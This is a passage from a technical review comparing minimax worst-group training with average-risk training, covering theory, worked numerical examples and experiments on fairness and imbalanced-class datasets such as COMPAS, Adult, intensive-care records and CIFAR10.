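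A more serious limit is that the theorems cover only training error. If no two training examples have the same x, a sufficiently flexible model can satisfy recoverability by memorising each person's group. In the two-slope example, such an interpolating model could fit all the training data exactly from x alone, with zero training error in both groups. But for new people x carries no information about the group, so no model can do better than a compromise slope. For the result to be useful in practice, the group must also be recoverable from the inputs for new cases.

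The theorems also assume that training finds the exact minimum and that the training data are representative of the data the model will be used on. Singh and colleagues suspect that imperfect optimisation explains some inconsistent results in their neural network experiments.

### The best predictor with unlimited capacity

Martinez and colleagues removed both practical limits, assuming unlimited data and a model class that contains every function of the inputs. Let p_k(x) be how common input x is in group k, and let p_k(y|x) be the probability of outcome y for members of group k with that input. The best predicted probability under group weights λ_k is

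h(y|x) = Σ_k λ_k p_k(x) p_k(y|x) / Σ_k λ_k p_k(x).

The formula blends the groups' own probabilities. Each group's share of the blend depends on its weight and on how common the input is among its members. The formula holds for log-loss and for the Brier score, which is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcome.

In an invented example, 20% of group A's members with a certain test result have a disease, compared with 60% of group B's. How much the weights affect the prediction depends on how strongly the test result indicates which group a person belongs to.

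| How common the result is in B relative to A | Prediction, weights 90% A and 10% B | Prediction, equal weights | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally common | 24.0% | 40.0% | 16.0 points |
| 9 times | 40.0% | 56.0% | 16.0 points |
| 99 times | 56.7% | 59.6% | 2.9 points |
| 999 times | 59.6% | 60.0% | 0.3 points |

For the Brier score, each group's error then has two parts:

error of group k = noise_k + average squared distance between p_k(y|x) and h(y|x).

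The weights affect only the distance. For log-loss, the noise is the remaining uncertainty about the outcome within the group, and the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the prediction is from the group's own probabilities. The same reasoning applies to regression, with average outcomes in place of probabilities. In the two-slope example, the noise is zero, the blend is λx, and the distances are the errors (1 − λ)² and λ².

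Martinez and colleagues identified two situations in which the weights stop mattering:

- **The outcome is independent of the group given the inputs.** Every group then has the same p_k(y|x), and blending identical probabilities gives the same result whatever the weights.
- **The inputs reveal the group.** Each x then occurs in only one group, so the formula contains one term, whose weight cancels.

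In both situations the distance is zero and every group reaches its own lowest possible error. Singh and colleagues proved a version of the independence result for training data. It requires the model to make the best possible prediction at every x, but not to recover the groups.

With limited capacity, weights can matter even in these favourable situations. Suppose that y = x² for everyone, with x = 1 for everyone in group A and x = 2 for everyone in group B. The outcome depends only on x, and x determines the group. But the model t·x is exact for group A only at t = 1 and for group B only at t = 2. No value of t is exact for both, so the weights can affect which value is chosen. With an added term in x², the model can fit both groups exactly.

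Statisticians know this problem from covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes between training and use but the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. Shimodaira showed in 2000 that if the model class contains the true relation, unweighted training finds the best predictor given enough data. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) explains that an over-constrained model may fit well only in some regions of the inputs, so it helps to give representative examples more weight. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) reaches the same conclusion in its review of earlier work on parametric models, which have a fixed number of parameters.

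When the class is adequate, weighting can do harm by using the data less efficiently. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) gives a proof for a large set of problems. With n training examples, unweighted maximum likelihood has an excess loss on the new population that shrinks roughly like

Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n,

where I_S and I_T measure how much information the training inputs and the new inputs carry about the model's parameters. No method can improve on this rate in the worst case. Weighted training needs more data, and its guarantee requires a limit on how much more common any input can be in the new population. When the class doesn't contain the true relation, the ranking can reverse, and weighted training is the best possible method for certain worst cases.

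### A classifier that has to discard a feature

Groups can also conflict because different inputs are useful for classifying them. In a standard example, a classifier that distinguishes waterbirds from landbirds relies on the background, because most waterbirds in the training photographs are on water. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) analysed a simple version with two numerical features.

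Let the label y and the background a each be +1 or −1. The core feature z_c is normally distributed with mean y·μ_c, and the spurious feature z_s is normally distributed with mean a·μ_s. Both have variance 1. In the easy group the background matches the label, and in the hard group it doesn't. A linear classifier predicts the sign of w₁z_s + w₂z_c. Scaling the coefficients so that w₁² + w₂² = 1 doesn't change its predictions, and its error rates are then

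- easy group: Φ(−(w₂μ_c + w₁μ_s))
- hard group: Φ(−(w₂μ_c − w₁μ_s)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Any use of the spurious feature helps one group and hurts the other, so the worst-group error is Φ(−(w₂μ_c − |w₁|μ_s)). It is lowest at w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1. The minimax classifier therefore ignores the background completely and is wrong in Φ(−μ_c) of cases in both groups.

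Classifiers trained separately for each group can use both features, because the background has the same relationship to the label throughout a group. Their error is Φ(−√(μ_s² + μ_c²)). The table uses μ_s = 2 and μ_c = 1, as Garg and colleagues do, and assumes that 95% of cases are in the easy group.

| Classifier | Error, easy group | Error, hard group | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, lowest average error | 1.9% | 72.0% | 5.4% |
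| Linear, minimax | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Separate classifier for each group | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

Minimax training lowers the hard group's error by 56 points and raises the average error by about 10. It still falls 14.6 points short of the separate classifiers. Garg and colleagues propose a tree-shaped network to close this gap, and they argue that its separate branches for easy and hard cases do so.

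In their Gaussian model, however, no network can remove the gap. If the two groups have equal weight, each label appears equally often with each background, so z_s carries no information about the label, and the best classifier of any kind is the sign of z_c. Its mean error over the two groups is 15.9%. The worst-group error can't be below the mean, so no function of z_s and z_c can beat the linear minimax classifier. The separate classifiers do better only because they are given whether the background matches the label, which a network can't recover for a new case, however large its capacity.

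Garg and colleagues also state that a gap exists whenever the two groups have different best classifiers. This can be false when the groups have unequal noise. In the two-slope example, add noise with variance 1 to group B's outcomes, so that its error becomes t² + 1. Minimax training then chooses t = 0, which is group B's best slope. The worst-group error is 1, the same as with separate models, even though group A's best slope is 1. Minimax training lowers group B's error from 1.81 to 1, but it raises group A's error from 0.01 to 1 and the average from 0.19 to 1.

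*The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* gives a general condition for avoiding this outcome in linear regression with two groups. The noise variances must differ by no more than the extra error that the noisier group's best model causes in the other group. In the two-slope example, that extra error is 1. If group B's noise variance σ² is below 1, the minimax slope is (1 − σ²)/2, so group A still has some influence. *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias* describes a similar danger in neural networks, where one group can dominate because the model does badly on it even when trained on that group alone. Before reweighting, developers can check for this by training a model on just the worst group.

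### Estimating the compromise from limited data

So far the slopes have come from exact averages, but a real developer has to estimate them. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* analyses the cost of doing so for linear regression with two groups that have different coefficients and must share one model. In the case of one input, let s_A and s_B be the mean squares of the input in each group, and β_A and β_B the groups' own best slopes. The best shared slope is

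t = (λ s_A β_A + (1 − λ) s_B β_B) / (λ s_A + (1 − λ) s_B).

With several inputs, covariance matrices replace the mean squares. The formula shows that balancing produced the minimax slope in the two-slope example only because the inputs were equally spread out in both groups. If the mean square in group B were 4, equal weights would give a slope of 0.2, with errors of 0.64 for group A and 0.16 for group B, so balancing would have overcorrected and made group A the worst-off group. The minimax slope would be 1/3, with an error of 0.44 in both groups.

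If the developer knows how spread out the inputs are, perhaps from a large set of records without outcomes, fitting each group separately and combining the fits with this formula is the best method in the worst case. Its expected excess error doesn't depend on how much the groups' slopes differ. If the developer doesn't know the spread, weighted least squares is the best method up to a constant factor, but it has a second source of error. Even with noise-free outcomes, a sample in which group A's inputs happen to be unusually spread out pulls the fitted slope towards group A's. This error grows with the square of the difference between the groups' slopes.

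The approximate increases in weighted error below are for the two-slope example with normally distributed inputs, 900 examples from group A, 100 from group B, and a noise variance of 1 in both groups.

| Weight on group B | From noisy outcomes | From unknown spread | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0010 | 0.0002 | 0.0012 |
| 50% | 0.0028 | 0.0014 | 0.0042 |

Balancing more than triples the error from estimating the slope, because the estimate relies more on the 100 examples from group B. This error is still tiny beside the 0.56 reduction in group B's error. But estimation error grows with the number of inputs, with or without balancing, so a group with only a few examples per input could lose much of the benefit.

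A small rise in average error can hide a larger shift between groups. Suppose the developer aims for the average-risk slope of 0.9 but gets 0.92 by chance. The weighted error rises by only 0.0004, while group B's error rises by 0.036 and group A's falls by 0.004. This happens because the weighted error is flat at its minimum, while each group's own error still changes with the slope there. In large samples, each group has a nearly even chance of benefiting from estimation error, although both can't benefit at once.

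Collecting equal numbers of examples from each group doesn't necessarily make estimation error affect the groups equally. In simulations with 15 inputs and 30 examples per group, estimation error added more to the error of the group whose inputs were more spread out. When the inputs were equally spread out but one group had 50 examples and the other 30, both groups' errors rose by about the same amount, because they shared one imperfect model.

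The best way to divide a data-collection budget depends on whether noisy outcomes or unknown spread causes more error. When noisy outcomes cause more, it is better to collect more data from the group with the higher weight, noisier outcomes or more spread-out inputs. When unknown spread causes more, roughly equal samples are best. In the simulations, the best division moved towards equal samples as the groups' coefficients moved further apart.

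These results apply to weights fixed in advance, but minimax training chooses its weights after seeing the errors. Another theorem in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* covers this case by bounding the difference between the estimated model's group errors and the intended ones for all weights at once. Each group's contribution to the bound shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of its sample size, so halving both contributions takes about four times as much data from each group.

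## Maximum error over classes or over quartiles of the target

A flexible model can avoid the trade-off between groups if the outcome is independent of the group given the inputs, or if the inputs determine the group. Groups based on sex or age can meet either condition. When the outcome defines the groups, both conditions require the inputs to determine a case's class or quartile exactly, which they rarely do. When they don't, people with identical inputs fall into different groups, and the weights determine which group the prediction favours, however flexible the model is.

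A model that always predicts one class makes no mistakes on that class's members. When the model class includes these constant models, each class's excess error equals its error, so developers don't have to choose which to minimise.

### Two overlapping classes

Suppose a medical test gives each person a score. Among healthy people, who make up 90% of the population, scores are normally distributed with mean −1 and variance 1. Among people with a disease, the mean is 1 and the variance is the same. With weight λ on the disease class, the best classifier predicts disease when the score is above ½ ln((1 − λ)/λ).

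| Weight on disease class | Threshold | Error, healthy | Error, diseased | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (average-risk) | 1.10 | 1.8% | 53.9% | 7.0% |
| 20% | 0.69 | 4.5% | 37.9% | 7.9% |
| 30% | 0.42 | 7.7% | 28.2% | 9.8% |
| 40% | 0.20 | 11.5% | 21.3% | 12.4% |
| 50% (minimax) | 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |

No classifier that sees only the score can do better than any row of the table, so extra capacity would not help. As in the two-slope example, the early steps offer the best trade-off. The first 10 points of extra weight lower the error for diseased people by 16 points and raise overall error by 0.9 points. The last 10 lower it by 5.4 points and raise overall error by 3.4.

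Among 1,000 people, the average-risk classifier finds 46 of the 100 with the disease and raises 16 false alarms. The minimax classifier finds 84 and raises 143 false alarms. A person flagged by the average-risk classifier has a 74% chance of having the disease, compared with 37% for the minimax classifier.

False alarms matter most when follow-up is limited. *Imbalanced Classification under Capacity Constraints* (Fraiman and Fraiman, 2026) looks for the rule that detects the most rare cases when staff can check only a fixed share of the population. It proves that this rule is also the classifier with the lowest average error for some other pair of class shares, so a limit on follow-up implies a particular class weight. If a clinic can scan 100 of the 1,000 people, the best threshold is 0.72, which corresponds to a weight of 19% on the disease class and finds 61 of the diseased. The minimax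 classifier would flag 227 people, and scanning 100 of them at random would find about 37 cases, fewer than the 46 found under average-risk training.

Average-risk training can also produce a classifier that never predicts a rare class. In another of Fraiman and Fraiman's examples, the rare class makes up 1% of the cases and is normally distributed, while the common class has a heavy-tailed distribution. The average-risk classifier never predicts the rare class until the distance between the two centres reaches about 8.7 times the rare class's standard deviation.

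### Class weights as thresholds

Xu, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *Class-Weighted Classification*, analyse what happens when developers choose the wrong class weights. Let q₀ and q₁ multiply the losses of the common and the rare class. The best classifier predicts the rare class when its probability exceeds

t = q₀/(q₀ + q₁).

Training to minimize average risk sets both multipliers to 1, so the threshold t is 50%. Balancing the classes in the disease example sets them to 0.56 and 5, so t is 10%. A developer whose model gives accurate probabilities can therefore get the effect of different class weights after training by moving the threshold.

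If developers train with one set of weights but care about another, with multipliers q₀′ and q₁′ and threshold t′, part of the resulting error remains however much data they collect. Xu and colleagues prove that this part is at most

(q₀′ + q₁′) × |t − t′| × share of cases whose probability lies between the thresholds.

Suppose the developer in the disease example wants the lowest mean of the two class errors but uses average-risk training. The bound is 37 percentage points, while the actual loss is 12. The last factor in the bound is the informative one. About 16% of people have a disease probability between 10% and 50%, and class weights change only their predictions. When the inputs leave few cases in doubt, class weights have little effect.

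Heavier weights also make estimation harder. Xu and colleagues' bound on the error from estimating the probabilities is proportional to q₀ + q₁. In this example, balancing raises that sum from 2 to 5.6.

Balancing gives the minimax classifier in the disease example only because the two classes mirror each other. One of the distributions Xu and colleagues use for simulations lacks this symmetry. The input x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and when the rare class has a 10% share, its probability at x is x⁹. The exact errors follow.

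| Training | Error, common class | Error, rare class | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average-risk | 2.3% | 46.3% | 6.7% |
| Balancing | 14.8% | 7.7% | 14.1% |
| Minimax | 11.7% | 11.7% | 11.7% |

Balancing overcorrects, leaving the common class with the higher error. Minimax training puts only 40% of the weight on the rare class and achieves lower worst-class error and lower overall error than balancing.

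Xu and colleagues avoid relying on one set of weights by minimising the highest weighted error over a range of weights, with a cap on how far each class's weight can rise. They tested this with logistic regression on a dataset of seven forest types. Average-risk training had an overall error of 32.8% and a worst-class error of 51.1%. Balancing did worse on both, at 37.7% and 53.3%. The method with the lowest worst-class error reached 49.1%, but its overall error was 39.8%. Its caps are too loose to restrict the weights at the settings used, so it amounts to minimax training on a surrogate loss.

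Reweighting lowered the worst class's error by 2 points but raised the average error by 7, which is a poor trade. A linear model may be too simple to separate these seven types under any weights, but the experiment did not test a more flexible model. Training on the log-loss may also have shifted weight to a class other than the one with the highest error rate.

### Deaths in intensive care and types of skin lesion

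The trade-off was much better when Martinez and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care. Minimax training raised the worst group's accuracy from 19.0% to 72.6% and lowered overall accuracy from 89.5% to 76.2%. The groups differed in survival, age and ethnicity, but survival accounted for nearly all of the original gap in accuracy. Under average-risk training, accuracy was about 98% or 99% in every group of survivors and between 19% and 35% in every group of patients who died. Among patients over 55 who died, it was 21.2% for white patients and 19.0% for others.

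The group accuracies imply approximate counts for 1,000 patients, of whom 114 died.

| Training | Deaths correctly predicted | Survivors wrongly predicted to die |
|---|---|---|
| Average-risk | 25 | 16 |
| Balancing | 79 | 170 |
| Minimax | 85 | 210 |

Balancing adds about three false alarms for each extra death it predicts, and going from balancing to minimax adds nearly seven. Low capacity probably doesn't explain the trade-off, because the model was a large neural network that took the frequencies of 10,000 words from the clinical notes as inputs. The notes leave many patients' survival uncertain, and Martinez and colleagues stopped training when results on held-out patients no longer improved, before the network could memorise who had died.

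For skin lesions, Martinez and colleagues found no significant gap by age or race, so they used the seven diagnoses as groups. The table gives the accuracy for three of them.

| Lesion type | Share of images | Average-risk | Balancing | Minimax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common moles | 67% | 93.7% | 73.5% | 64.1% |
| Melanoma | 11.1% | 43.7% | 58.1% | 67.5% |
| Dermatofibroma, a benign growth | 1.1% | 2.6% | 75.7% | 69.6% |

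Under minimax training, accuracy on each of the seven types is between 63.9% and 71.2%. Overall accuracy, calculated from the class figures, falls from about 78% to about 65%.

Balancing helped the rarest type most, but melanoma needed weights that respond to errors. Melanoma isn't especially rare in this dataset, and its low accuracy under balancing suggests that it is hard to distinguish from the other types. The dermatofibroma figures are imprecise because each test set contains only about 20 images of it, so one image changes the accuracy by about 5 points. Minimax training treats mistaking a melanoma for a mole as no worse than mistaking a mole for a melanoma, unless the developer gives the two mistakes different losses.

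### Rare classes in deep networks

When a class has very few examples, the weights and measured errors are both unreliable. *Deep Minimax Classifiers for Imbalanced Datasets* (Choi and Seo, 2025) changes both steps of minimax training to deal with this.

The first change concerns how weights enter the loss. Because weights have almost no effect on a network that fits its training examples, Choi and Seo instead adjust the scores that the network gives to the classes. During training they add

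τ × ln(class's share of the training data / its target weight)

to each class's score. For a class with 0.2% of the data and a target weight of 18%, the logarithm is about −4.5. The network has to give the class a higher raw score to overcome this handicap. The handicap no longer applies at prediction time, so the network predicts the class more readily. With unlimited data and τ = 1, this gives the best classifier for the target weights. With less data, a larger τ moves the boundaries further.

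Choi and Seo also change how the weights move. They hold out a fifth of the training data, find the classes with the highest errors on it, and shift all the weights slightly towards those classes. As in APStar, the step does not depend on how large those errors are. At the end, they hold the weights fixed and train further on all the training data.

In a simulation with ten classes and 16 examples per class, the true worst class was among the three apparent worst more than 99% of the time. The paper's hardest ten-class experiment provides less information than that, because it holds out only 10 of each rare class's 50 training images and the method follows only the single worst class.

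That experiment uses CIFAR10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Five classes keep all 5,000 of their training images each, and the other five keep 50 each. The test set has the same number of images from every class, so the average below weights all classes equally.

| Method | Worst-class accuracy | Average over classes |
|---|---|---|
| Average-risk | 3.2% | 56.8% |
| Weighted loss, by class size | 6.1% | 58.2% |
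| Minimax with weighted losses | 27.4% | 64.5% |
| Adjusted scores, by class size | 41.7% | 72.2% |
| Minimax with adjusted scores | 51.5% | 65.9% |

The adjusted scores matter more than the new update. They reach 43.7% on the worst class with the older exponential update, while the new update reaches only 25.0% with weighted losses.

Minimax training seems to improve both columns over average-risk training, but only because the test set has far more examples of the rare classes than the training data. In one average-risk run, accuracy was about 96% on the common classes and 17% on the rare ones. A minimax run reached about 69% and 64%. With the training mix, in which 99% of images come from common classes, overall accuracy would fall from about 95% to 69%. Whether the minimax network is better on average depends on how common the rare classes are when the network is used.

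The advantage over other methods also shrinks when the rare classes have more data. When class sizes fall gradually from 5,000 to 500, Choi and Seo's method reached 74.5% accuracy on the worst class and 81.1% on average. A competing method that sets wider margins for small classes did better on both, with 76.9% and 86.0%. On CIFAR100, with half of the 100 classes cut to a tenth of their size, minimax training with adjusted scores reached 16.0% on the worst class. Adjusting scores by class size reached only 13.0%, but its average accuracy was almost 5 points higher.

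*Confusion-Aware Spectral Regularizer for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) also reports that existing methods' worst-class accuracy carries over poorly from training to test images. It proposes penalising a measure of how heavily the network confuses classes on the training data, with more weight on small classes. The supporting theorem bounds worst-class error by this measure plus a term for the model's complexity, so lower confusion on the training images doesn't by itself guarantee low error on new ones.

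### Quartiles of a numerical target

With a numerical target, a large gap can appear without any shortage of data, because quartiles are equal in size. Suppose that the outcome y is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the input x equals y plus independent noise of variance 1. The prediction is a·x. The mean squared error in a quartile is then

(1 − a)² × (average of y² in the quartile) + a².

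The average of y² is 1.857 in the top and bottom quartiles and 0.143 in the two middle ones.

| Slope a | Error, outer quartiles | Error, middle quartiles | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (average-risk) | 0.714 | 0.286 | 0.500 |
| 0.55 | 0.679 | 0.331 | 0.505 |
| 0.65 (minimax) | 0.650 | 0.440 | 0.545 |
| 1 (equal errors) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The gap comes from shrinkage towards the mean. Half the variation in x is noise, so people with x = 2 have an average outcome of 1, and the best prediction for them is 1. But people whose outcome is 2 have an average x of 2, so their predictions average 1, which is too low. The model is right on average at every value of x, but it still underestimates high outcomes and overestimates low ones. If the groups were quartiles of x instead, the average-risk model's error would be 0.5 in every group.

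A steeper slope reduces the shrinkage but passes on more of the noise. Only a slope of 1 removes the shrinkage completely, and its average error equals that of predicting 0 for everyone. Minimax training stops at 0.65, the best slope for the outer quartiles alone. The outer quartiles still have the highest error at that slope, so they receive all the weight and the middle half of the data receives none. Their error falls by 0.064, while the middle quartiles' error rises by 0.154. A slope of 0.55 is a more attractive compromise because it gives the outer quartiles more than half of the improvement with a ninth of the increase in average error.

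A more flexible model doesn't remove this conflict. The straight line 0.5x already has the lowest average error of any function, and reweighting changes which function is best. If examples from the outer quartiles count three times as much as the others, the best prediction at x = 1 rises from 0.50 to 0.71. A suitable curve can lower the worst quartile's error slightly below 0.650, but no function can bring it below 0.5, because the average error is at least 0.5 and the worst of four equal-sized groups can't have a lower error than the average. Better inputs help far more than a more flexible model. A second, equally noisy measurement of y would reduce the outer quartiles' error to 0.43 and the average to 0.33 without any reweighting.

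The result also depends on how finely the developer divides the target. With a linear model, the same example gives the following errors. The average-risk model's average error is 0.5 in each row.

| Equal-sized groups | Worst-group error, average-risk | Worst-group error, minimax | Average error, minimax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.714 | 0.650 | 0.545 |
| 10 | 1.062 | 0.765 | 0.640 |
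| 100 | 2.050 | 0.878 | 0.786 |

The error is large for extreme outcomes, which shows when the outcomes are divided into hundredths but not when they are divided at the median. Minimax training over the hundredths more than halves this error but raises the average error by more than half.

Researchers studying imbalanced regression, where some ranges of the target have few examples, must also choose how to group examples. *Model-agnostic Mitigation Strategies of Data Imbalance for Regression* (2025) describes measuring error separately in bins of the target, but warns that a small shift in a boundary can greatly change the estimated error of a bin with few cases. Quartiles avoid nearly empty bins, but they may not match the ranges that matter in practice, such as dangerously high blood pressure.

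*Exposing Blind Spots in Deep Imbalanced Regression Evaluation* (2026) says that models trained to minimize average risk usually have low error where outcomes are common and higher error in the tails. Researchers often report separate errors for target ranges with many, some and few examples, but these can rank models in different orders. In one constructed comparison, the model with the highest error in the range with many examples has the lowest error in the other two. The paper instead proposes a balanced error over bins of the target range, divided by the error of a constant prediction to make results comparable across nine datasets. This balanced average can be low even when one bin has a very high error, so a low score doesn't establish that the maximum error is low.

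There is little direct evidence on minimising the highest quartile error. These studies support the claim that errors rise in the tails, but they don't measure how much minimax training over quartiles lowers the maximum error on real data or how much it raises the average. The size of the trade-off in the worked example depends on the normal distributions and noise level used, so it can't be used to predict the trade-off on other datasets.

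## Experiments on tabular data with simple and flexible models

Researchers have tested minimax training far more often on groups defined by race, sex or age than on quartiles of a target. Most of these tests use tabular data, where each row describes one person or place and each column holds one input. If the model's limited capacity causes the trade-off between groups, minimax training should help the worst group when the model is linear but make little difference when it is a large neural network or a random forest, which combines many deep decision trees.

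### Trade-offs with linear models

Diana and colleagues tried their reweighting algorithm, MinimaxFair, on linear models. They report training errors for the datasets most relevant to fairness, which are small.

| Dataset | Examples | Groups | Target | Errors measured on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 1,594 | largest racial group in the community | violent crime rate | training data |
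| COMPAS | 4,904 | race and sex | reoffending within two years | training data |
| Bike | 8,760 | season | hourly bicycle rentals in Seoul | training and held-out data |
| Internet Traffic | 50,790 | network protocol | whether a connection is legitimate | training and held-out data |

The Communities and Crime dataset combines US census, policing and crime data from the 1990s. Under average-risk training, communities where Black residents were the largest group had the highest mean squared error. Communities where white residents were the largest group had the lowest, at 0.005. Minimax training reduced the highest error to slightly under 0.02. Three of the four groups then had nearly equal errors, and the white communities had a slightly lower error.

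Diana and colleagues give the highest starting error as 0.3, which is probably a misprint for 0.03. Abernethy and colleagues used the same data and give the target's range as 0 to 1, so guessing 0.5 for every community would keep the error at or below 0.25. The correction makes the tradeoff look much worse. With a starting error of 0.03, minimax training cut the typical miss for Black communities only from 0.17 to 0.14, rather than from 0.55 to 0.14. If the other figures are right, the typical miss for white communities roughly doubled, from 0.07 to almost 0.14.

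On Diana and colleagues' full trade-off curve, average error rose smoothly as the maximum group error fell, and it rose fastest near the minimax end, as in the two-slope example. All these errors are probably lower than they would be on new communities. With 133 inputs and 1,594 communities, ordinary least squares would typically have about 19% more error on new data than on its training data. Moving weight to smaller groups widens that gap.

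On the Bike data, the only difference between the minimax and equal-error models was that equalising raised the errors for autumn and winter to the level of spring and summer, without lowering the error for any season. The minimax model's errors were nearly identical on the training data and on the quarter of the data that Diana and colleagues held out. This isn't surprising, because each season had about 1,600 training examples for 19 inputs.

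COMPAS contains arrest records from Broward County, Florida, compiled by the news organisation ProPublica. The equal-error model did worse than the minimax model for every group, with errors of 38% to 39% compared with about 29.5% to 32.5%. Part of this difference comes from the models rather than from the goal of equal errors. The inputs included race and sex, so a rule that randomly changed some answers for the groups with lower error could have equalised the errors at 32.5%. The equal-error algorithm, which used a heuristic to fit linear classifiers, found nothing close to that.

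Diana and colleagues also used COMPAS to test caps on the false positive rate. The model with the lowest average error had a false positive rate of about 37% in its worst group. Capping that rate at 5% gave an overall error of 39%, and capping it at zero gave 44%, which is the error from never predicting that anyone will reoffend.

When Abernethy and colleagues divided the people in COMPAS into four racial groups, their accelerated method put all the weight on African Americans within a few hundred steps. The minimax model was therefore the linear model that fitted African Americans best. MinimaxFair moved towards the same weights but needed thousands of rounds to get close.

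Results on new data are more modest. Abernethy and colleagues predicted hospital readmission from 101,766 records of patients with diabetes, with five age bands as groups, and kept a third of the records for testing. Minimax logistic regression had lower error than average-risk training for the two oldest bands. But the whole trade-off curve covered a very small range, and they note that there was little trade-off to make. A small neural network, with hidden layers of 10 and 5 units, also reduced the worst group's error on the test records.

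Good training results did not always carry over to new data, even with so many records. MinimaxFair generalised well on the diabetes data when Abernethy and colleagues used a moderate penalty on large coefficients. With a penalty 100 times smaller, its test errors were far higher than its training errors. On the Internet Traffic data, Diana and colleagues found a highest group error of 0.22% in training and 0.29% on held-out connections. The gap is tiny, but the worst group in training was not the worst on the held-out connections, so the group with the highest training error isn't always the one that most needs help.

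### Income and credit

The Adult dataset is a standard benchmark in which models use US census records to predict who has a high income. Martinez and colleagues trained logistic regression on it, with men and women as the groups and sex withheld from the inputs.

| Training | Accuracy, women | Accuracy, men | Log-loss, women | Log-loss, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-risk | 92.3% | 80.5% | 0.204 | 0.411 |
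| Balancing | 92.3% | 80.3% | 0.204 | 0.416 |
| Minimax | 91.9% | 81.0% | 0.204 | 0.395 |

Minimax training raised men's accuracy by half a point, about as much as the results varied between the five random splits of the data. Men make up 68% of the records and also have the higher error rate. Balancing therefore moved weight from the worst group, men, to women, and men's accuracy fell slightly.

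The small gain apparently didn't worsen performance elsewhere. Weighting the group figures by size gives an overall accuracy of 84.3% for average-risk training and 84.5% for minimax training, and men's log-loss fell while women's stayed the same. The improvement therefore can't be the result of trading one group's error for another's. An exactly fitted average-risk model must have the lowest average log-loss in its class on its own training data, so the improvement probably comes from how the models were fitted or from chance differences between training and test data.

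With four groups, defined by sex and ethnicity, even the small gain disappeared. Worst-group accuracy was 80.6% under both kinds of training, and overall accuracy was 84.7% for average-risk training and 84.5% for minimax.

The German Credit dataset has 1,000 loan applicants, 30% of them women. Minimax training raised women's accuracy from 70.7% to 72.5% and men's from 71.2% to 71.6%. But women's accuracy under average-risk training had a standard deviation of 7.3 points across the five splits, so their 1.8-point gain could easily be due to chance.

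The same algorithm raised worst-group accuracy by 54 points in the intensive care data, where the groups were defined partly by survival. Logistic regression has low capacity, so low capacity alone doesn't create a large trade-off. The best model also has to differ between groups, and it apparently doesn't differ much between men and women in the Adult data.

In 2026 Tanji and colleagues ran a much larger set of experiments with linear models, but it adds less than its size suggests. They took eleven sources, including Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, and split the census data by state, year and region, which gave 785 datasets in total. They used ridge regression, logistic regression and a smoothed linear support vector machine. Their method searches the Pareto front for the model that does best on a fairness measure chosen by the user, and minimax training is one of the methods they compare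 it with.

They report that their method improves the chosen measure over minimax training without lowering accuracy on test data. This is roughly what one would expect, since minimax training has only one goal and they judged it on seven measures of unfairness. None of their comparison methods, as they define them, is average-risk training. The "uniform" method gives every group the same total weight, which is balancing. The "balanced" method makes a group's total weight inversely proportional to its size, so a group with 10% of the data gets 90% of the weight. The comparison therefore doesn't measure how much better or worse minimax training is than ordinary training.

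### Thirty-six datasets and five kinds of model

Singh and colleagues made that comparison to test their theorem that average-risk training is already best for every group when the groups are recoverable and the model class is rich enough. They assembled 36 datasets, ranging from 299 patients with heart disease to almost 380,000 people in Californian census data. Every outcome was binary, such as employed or not. The inputs included group membership, so the groups were recoverable.

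They trained five kinds of model on 70% of each dataset and tested them on the rest:

- logistic regression
- linear support vector machines
- decision trees of depth 8
- random forests
- neural networks with two hidden layers of 1,024 units

Minimax training used MinimaxFair for up to 10,000 rounds, or 200 for neural networks. Gradient-boosted trees, which build each tree to correct the errors of earlier ones, were also tried but left out because the minimax solver stopped after fewer than ten rounds.

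An ordinary significance test assumes that two methods are equally good, so a high p-value may only mean there is too little data. Singh and colleagues wanted evidence that two methods are nearly the same, so they reversed the assumption. Their equivalence test assumes that the methods' average worst-group accuracies differ by at least one percentage point, and a p-value below 0.05 counts as evidence against this. Their non-inferiority test assumes that average-risk training is worse by at least one point. A low p-value in this test is evidence that average-risk training is less than one point worse, and it may well be better.

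The equivalence test uses one difference between the methods from each dataset, and its p-value depends on both the average of these differences and how much they vary. Suppose minimax training is ahead by an average of 0.2 points across 36 datasets. If the differences have a standard deviation of 2 points, the test gives p = 0.011, but if the standard deviation is 6 points, it gives p = 0.21. A high p-value therefore means only that the test failed to establish equivalence, which is much weaker than evidence of a difference.

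We can also use the two p-values together to estimate roughly how far apart the methods were. The last column of the table gives this estimate for worst-group accuracy on test data.

| Model | Non-inferiority p | Equivalence p | Average lead of average-risk training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.0004 | 0.37 | 0.8 points |
| Linear support vector machine | below 0.0001 | 0.99 | more than 1 point |
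| Decision tree, depth 8 | below 0.0001 | 0.47 | about 1 point |
| Random forest | below 0.0001 | 0.20 | 0.7 to 1 point |
| Neural network | below 0.0001 | 0.92 | more than 1 point |

Average-risk training was non-inferior to minimax training for every kind of model, including logistic regression. The two procedures did not pass the equivalence test in any of these cases, because average-risk training outperformed minimax training by too much. Someone working with similar datasets would have little reason to choose minimax training, whatever the model.

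The lead is questionable as a test of the theory, though, because MinimaxFair must often have failed to find the minimax model. On training data, an exact minimax model can't have a higher worst-group loss than an average-risk model from the same class. Yet for every kind of model except logistic regression, the average-risk models had the lower worst-group log-loss on training data, by more than 0.01 on average. MinimaxFair's guarantee requires an exact fit in every round, which these methods don't provide. For random forests and neural networks, the results therefore don't show whether the minimax model offers no advantage or MinimaxFair didn't find it.

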